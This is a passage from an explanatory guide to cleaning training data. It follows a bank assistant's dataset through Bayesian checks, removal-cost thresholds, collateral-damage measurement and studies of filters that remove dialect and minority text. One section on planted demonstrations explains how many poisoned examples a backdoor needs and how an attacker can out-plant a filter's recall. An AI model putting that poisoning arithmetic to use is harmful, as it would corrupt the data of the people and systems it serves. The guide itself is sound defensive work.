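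Reviewing similar examples together can also show that a labeling rule is missing. The reviewers of the tobacco documents found scanned checks under both "budget" and "invoice". One check filed under "invoice" could pass for an isolated mistake, but checks made up 8.8% of the budget pages they had reviewed and 3.8% of the invoices. They therefore wrote a rule that put all checks under "budget". They noticed a similar split in press releases only after reading a large part of two categories.

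### The deposit-box answer through all five checks

Suppose 50% of the bank's earlier flagged answers were errors, 10% were planted and 40% were rare but correct. The bank can use these percentages as starting probabilities for the deposit-box answer. After each check, it multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of getting the check's result if that explanation were true, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The chances below are invented, and a real bank would have to estimate them from cases it has already settled.

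| Check and result | Chance if error | Chance if planted | Chance if rare | New odds: error / planted / rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors: the 15 nearest answers are for living customers, and all ask the security questions | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 63% / 4% / 33% |
| Language models: most of them would ask the security questions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 71% / 5% / 24% |
| Origin: 9 of the contributor's 12 answers were flagged | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 26% / 21% / 53% |
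| Origin: the contributor is the legal specialist, and all 12 answers match real chats over two years | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 27% / 2% / 71% |
| Fresh answers: two of three employees ask for the court document, and the third withdraws a different answer on rereading | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 5% / under 1% / 95% |
| New examples: employees ask for the court document in all five new cases | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 2% / under 1% / 98% |

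After the first check, for instance, the weights are 50 × 0.9 = 45, 10 × 0.3 = 3 and 40 × 0.6 = 24. Dividing each weight by the total of 72 gives the new probabilities. A planted answer is less likely to produce this result because it usually comes with other planted answers that also skip the questions. The models have a 60% chance of objecting even to a correct answer, because they may never have read the bank's rule.

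After the two easiest checks, the answer looks more like an error than it did at the start. A bank that deleted it at that point would have lost a correct example. The specialist's flag rate raises the probability that the answer was planted from 5% to 21%, and the matching chats then lower it to 2%.

The last two checks aren't independent, since all the employees use the same rulebook, so the chance of five matches with a wrong answer is 0.2 in the table, higher than the 0.05 calculated earlier. If the rulebook is out of date, both checks will fail, so someone should confirm the rule with the legal department.

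The same answer could also have turned out to be planted. Suppose the 12 answers had all come from the contractor's account in one afternoon, with no matching chats. If the chance of finding this were 0.05 for an error, 0.9 for a plant and 0.03 for a rare case, the probabilities after the fourth row would be 6%, 87% and 7%. Asking employees whether the answer follows the rules wouldn't rule out a plant, because a correct answer can also carry a trigger.

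## Deciding what to do and checking for damage

The deposit-box answer took several rounds of checking to settle. The bank can't check every flagged example that thoroughly, so it has to make most decisions for whole groups of flags. To do that, it needs to know roughly how many of the flags are real errors.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 examples, and a filter flags 80% of the wrong ones, 40% of the rare but correct ones and 1% of the rest.

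| Kind of example | In the dataset | Flagged | Left if the bank removes every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Rare and correct | 3,000 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Ordinary and correct | 96,000 | 960 | 95,040 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,960 | 97,040 |

Removing every flagged example lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.2%, but only 27% of the flagged examples are wrong. The bank loses three rare examples for every two errors it removes.

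A second round would be worse. If the bank ran an equally good filter with independent mistakes on the remaining 97,040 examples, it would flag 160 errors, 720 rare examples and about 950 ordinary ones. Precision would fall to 9% because fewer errors would be left to find, and the bank would remove 4.5 rare examples for every error.

### Checking a random sample of the flags

In practice, nobody knows these numbers in advance. The bank can estimate precision by drawing 100 of the 2,960 flags at random and having staff judge each one. Suppose 27 turn out to be wrong. The standard error of that estimate is

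√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.27 × 0.73/100) ≈ 0.044.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 18% to 36%, so the flags contain between 540 and 1,060 real errors. Checking 400 flags would narrow the range to 23–31%.

The sample has to be random, because the 100 most suspicious flags usually contain more errors than the rest. Staff should also record how many of the valid examples are rare, since that affects how much harm removing them would do. A larger sample doesn't correct for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly reject 10% of valid examples, they will count about 34 errors in the sample instead of 27.

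Estimating recall takes much more work, because the missed errors are spread thinly over the unflagged examples. A random sample of 100 unflagged examples would contain no errors 81% of the time, and finding none is compatible with almost 3,000 missed errors in total. If staff checked 3,000 unflagged examples and found six errors, the bank could conclude that the filter missed between about 70 and 420 in total.

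### When removal is worth it

Let p be the probability that a flagged example is bad, v the value of keeping it if it is valid, and h the harm it does if it is bad. Both v and h could be measured in future mistakes by the assistant. Removing the example prevents ph mistakes on average and causes (1 − p)v, so removal is worthwhile when

p > v/(v + h).

If v is 1 and h is 4, the cutoff is 20%. The flags have a precision of 27%, which justifies removing every flagged message if each valid one is worth 1. But if a rare example is worth 10, because the model can't learn the same thing from other examples, removal prevents 800 × 4 = 3,200 mistakes and causes 1,200 × 10 + 960 × 1 = 12,960. The cutoff for a rare example is 10/14, or 71%, so the bank should estimate p and v separately for each kind of flagged message. One of 243 balance queries is worth almost nothing, so the bank can delete a doubtful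 one on weak evidence.

Being able to correct a label changes the calculation. Suppose there is a proposed new label that is right whenever the old one is wrong. The average value of each choice is then

- keep: (1 − p)v − ph
- remove: 0
- correct: pv − (1 − p)h.

For an ordinary example with v = 1 and h = 4, the bank should keep the label if p is below 20%, correct it if p is above 80%, and remove the example in between. For a rare example with v = 10 and h = 4, it should keep the label below 50% and correct it above 50%. Removal is never the best choice here, and the same rule applies whenever the value of a valid example exceeds the harm of a bad one. With 77 tags, however, the proposed tag may also be wrong, so a correction needs stronger evidence than these thresholds imply.

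Nobody can measure v and h exactly for one example, but the bank can estimate them roughly for a whole kind of example. To do this, it can train without 100 verified examples of that kind, then with them, and then with the same 100 labeled wrongly.

### Why planted examples need a different rule

This rule assumes that each bad example does a fixed amount of harm, which isn't true of the contractor's forty demonstrations. Removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an h near zero and the rule would keep them all. But if the pattern needs at least 20 demonstrations to work, the first 20 removals leave the attack working and the 21st stops it.

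A filter that catches 80% of accidental errors prevents roughly 80% of their harm, but one that catches 80% of the contractor's forty leaves eight, which could be enough for another attack. If 250 planted documents are enough, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, an attacker who expects a filter with 80% recall can plant 1,250. Adding clean data isn't a reliable remedy either, since it sometimes strengthens a backdoor.

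The bank should therefore decide about each source as a whole. If q is the probability that the contractor planted the files, V their total value if they are honest, and H the harm of a working attack, removing them is worthwhile when q > V/(V + H). With forty demonstrations worth 10 each and an H of 100,000, the cutoff is 0.4%. A cutoff that low would exclude many honest contributors, including the legal specialist, whose flag rate alone raised the probability of planting to 21%. So the bank should take such files out of training at first, but delete them only if they fail a check of their origin.

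### Choosing an action

| Action | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Planted examples and unverifiable files from the same source; errors in common kinds of message that aren't worth correcting | Losing valid examples |
| Correct | Mislabeled examples and wrong answer keys, once outside evidence gives the right answer | Turning a valid example into an error |
| Down-weight | Doubtful examples of common kinds that nobody has time to check | Planted examples may still work, and rare ones may go unlearned |
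| Quarantine for review | Possible plants, rare examples with disputed labels, problems with unconfirmed keys | Nobody reviews them, so they are lost anyway |
| Keep | Rare and complex examples with confirmed labels; ambiguous ones, with every label that judges can defend | Any errors that reviewers missed stay in the data |

In the simple calculation above, halving an example's weight halves both its value and its harm, so an intermediate weight never beats the better of keeping and removing it. Down-weighting makes more sense when the bank doesn't trust its estimate of p, because it limits the damage if the estimate is wrong. It beat removal in the experiments on self-influence and on trusted examples in the prompt.

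*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes speech recognition for three languages, similarly warns from practice that heavy filtering can erase dialects, rare terms and difficult recordings. It recommends keeping hard but valid examples at a suitable weight, correcting or excluding invalid ones, and storing enough information to reverse each decision. For the bank, that means recording the original label, the score, the reviewer and the reason whenever it changes or removes anything.

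### Measuring the damage

Collateral damage is the loss of ability that comes from removing valid examples along with bad ones. The bank can measure it in four steps:

1. Before running any filter, set aside a test set with hand-verified labels, including separate groups of rare and complex cases.
2. Train one model on all the remaining data, one on the cleaned data, and one on data with the same number of examples removed at random.
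3. Repeat all three with several random seeds, drawing a new random removal each time.
4. Compare the results on each group of test cases separately.

Random removal shows how much of a change comes from having less data. Having less data accounted for most of the accuracy lost when Feldman and Zhang removed memorized images from ImageNet. Random removal is also a strong baseline. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) reports that methods for choosing training data often did worse than random selection outside their original setting.

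A filter may also remove more examples from some tags than from others. The bank can separate the effect of this imbalance from the effect of which individual examples the filter chooses by adding a control that randomly removes as many examples from each tag as the filter did. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found in *DRoP* that removing examples at random, with the same class proportions as a more elaborate method, often gave better accuracy on the worst class than the method itself.

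Several runs are necessary because results on small groups are unstable. If accuracy on rare cases varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs of each version give a margin of error of about 2.9 points on the difference. Twenty runs of each reduce it to about 1.3 points.

Average accuracy can improve while rare cases get much worse. If 3% of test cases are rare, and cleaning lowers accuracy on them by 20 points but raises it by 1 point on the rest, overall accuracy still rises by almost 0.4 points. Vysogorets and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, a method called Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy but did very badly on the worst classes. It removed the most data from classes that were already difficult, and when it kept only 10% of the dataset, some classes disappeared entirely. A bank cleaning its data would remove far less, but milder selection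 can also cause damage. Training on the easiest half of the preference pairs made Mistral-7B's answers more popular but halved its mathematics score.

### Three detectors that didn't improve an app-store model

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues tested removing training examples in September 2026 on a dataset of 870,514 Google Play apps. Each label records whether an app disappeared from the store between two observations. A model uses these labels to learn which apps Google will take down for breaking its rules, but they are unreliable because developers also withdraw harmless apps and Google hasn't caught every spam app.

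The researchers used three detectors. Isolation Forest flags apps whose features are unusual for their label. Neighborhood Disagreement flags an app if most of its nearest neighbors have the opposite label, and Prediction Inconsistency flags it if a held-out prediction contradicts the label. At least one detector flagged 45% of the apps, but all three flagged only 7,598, less than 1%. The researchers then removed the flagged apps from a training set of 609,359 and retrained. The AUC was 0.7927 before any removal.

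| Apps removed | Number removed from training | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by all three | 5,288 | −0.0003 |
| Isolation Forest | 30,430 | −0.0018 |
| Neighborhood Disagreement | 162,690 | −0.0048 |
| Prediction Inconsistency | 185,451 | −0.0232 |
| Flagged by any of the three | 275,254 | −0.0218 |

Other detector settings and a second training procedure didn't improve the results either. Reversing the labels of apps that all three had flagged changed the AUC by between −0.0055 and +0.0001. The researchers ran no significance tests, so the smallest changes may be due to chance.

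They offer three explanations. First, the set that all three detectors agreed on is too small to affect the result much. Second, the larger sets include difficult cases that the model needs. Third, the test labels come from the same process as the training labels, so they contain the same errors. For example, if a developer withdraws a harmless app, a model is marked wrong for correctly predicting that Google would not have removed it.

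The study had no random-removal control, but its other results suggest that the amount of data wasn't the problem. An ensemble of models trained on subsets of 100,000 apps had an AUC of 0.7941, and one trained on subsets of 2,000 had 0.7742. When the researchers removed the apps flagged by Prediction Inconsistency and trained on subsets of 100,000 of the remaining apps, the AUC was 0.7689. Removing the flagged apps therefore lowered the AUC more than shrinking the subsets to a fiftieth of their size.

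That still doesn't show whether the removed labels were right. The AUC would fall if the model lost valid hard examples, but also if it stopped reproducing errors that appear in the test labels too. To tell these apart, the researchers recommend building a test set with hand-corrected labels.

They did find signs that some of the flagged labels are misleading. A model trained only on apps that all three detectors had flagged had an AUC of 0.25, so its predictions were mostly backwards. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Prediction Inconsistency selects apps whose labels contradict their features, and training on such apps would give backwards predictions even if every label were correct. Removed apps that two malware-scanning tools had confirmed as risky were less than half as likely to be flagged by all three detectors as removed apps in general, which is stronger evidence.

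### Comparing removal rates between groups

The bank can check whose data a filter removes without retraining anything. Suppose it has 9,700 messages in English and 300 in Spanish, and the filter flags 388 of the English ones (4%) and 27 of the Spanish ones (9%). The higher Spanish rate could be justified if a new clerk has been mistagging those messages. So staff check a sample of flags in each language, and find that 40% of the flagged English messages are mislabeled but only 4 of the 27 Spanish ones are. Removing every flagged message would then wrongly delete about 2.4% of the English messages and 7.7% of the Spanish ones. The bank should make the same comparison for dialects, topics and contributors.

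In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how often filters remove text in African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. They counted documents in this variety in C4, a large collection of web text, with and without a block list of offensive words. Their counts imply that the list removed 37% of those documents but only about 8% of all documents. They also ran 16 automated filters on texts from another web collection, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans.

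Some of those removals may have been justified. The researchers used a classifier to find the texts, and when people checked C4 documents it was most confident about, fewer than a third had features of African American Language. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names.

Similar problems affect other kinds of text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that language-identification programs are unreliable on minority dialects, so filters that depend on them discard text in those dialects. *SLAyiNG* (2025) reports that a language model was worse at predicting queer slang terms with low quality-filter scores, though this correlation doesn't establish a cause. Toxicity scores showed no significant link. In tests on mostly English web text, the filters in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) removed programming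 code along with the noise. A separate test of symbolic problem-solving could measure the effect of losing that code.

The larger group can also lose more. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) removed the 20% of a fine-tuning dataset whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. In two parts of the dataset, the filter removed English examples at 1.46 and 1.73 times the rate of examples in other languages. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* found that the gradient method LESS selected very few of the hateful examples in a hate-speech dataset until it was keeping 90% of the data.

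### When filtering makes results worse for some groups

Unequal removal doesn't prove that the finished model gets worse. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested whether filtering has this effect on models that match images to text. They trained some models only on images with English captions, a common way to filter such data, and others on images with captions in any language, translated into English. They trained every model on 10 billion image-text pairs and ran each version three times.

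| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption for a photo (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% |

With the filter, accuracy on household objects was 62.4% for the richest homes and 29.9% for the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. Without it, the gap was 27.4 points. Anyone who looked only at ImageNet and COCO, two standard tests with mostly Western images, would have concluded that the filter helped.

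Translation accounts for part of the difference. With the captions left in their original languages, accuracy was 48.8% on household objects, hardly better than with the filter, and 46.2% on landmarks. The filter also selected captions by language and didn't look for errors, so the experiment shows how losing a group's data can affect accuracy but doesn't measure how often error detectors cause such a loss. Pouget and colleagues avoided most of the trade-off by training on all the data first and then briefly on English captions.

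In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues studied the effects of error correction by evaluating 26,400 models on five datasets of census, credit and health records. Replacing outlying values with typical ones lowered accuracy in 47.6% of comparisons. They measured equal opportunity as the gap between groups in the share of qualified people the model approves. This gap widened in 48.7% of comparisons and narrowed in only 3.7%.

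Correcting labels worked better. Reversing the labels that cleanlab flagged raised accuracy in 13 of 21 comparisons and improved equal opportunity in 17. But the gap between groups in precision, the share of approved people who were qualified, widened in 10 and narrowed in 7. So whether the correction was fair depends on which measure matters more for the decision. These results rely on test labels that nobody had verified.

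In most of Guha and colleagues' comparisons, cleanlab flagged a larger share of the privileged group. They suggest that detectors may miss errors that mainly affect disadvantaged groups, but they couldn't check this without verified labels. A low removal rate for a group therefore doesn't show that its labels are good.

Strict filtering can still help overall. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German language models did better on standard benchmarks after several passes through a small, high-quality selection than after one pass through a larger, less filtered collection. Those benchmarks might not show a loss on dialects or rare topics. In contrast, *FineVision* (2025) found that removing image-text data that a prompted model had scored as low quality generally worked no better than keeping all the data.

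Leaving errors in place can hurt small groups too. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) describes experiments that added label errors to different groups at the same rate. Calibration error changed 1.5 times as much for the minority group as for the majority. If the bank has time to review only some of its flags, it should start with those from its smallest groups, where a wrong label or a wrong deletion is likely to do the most harm.
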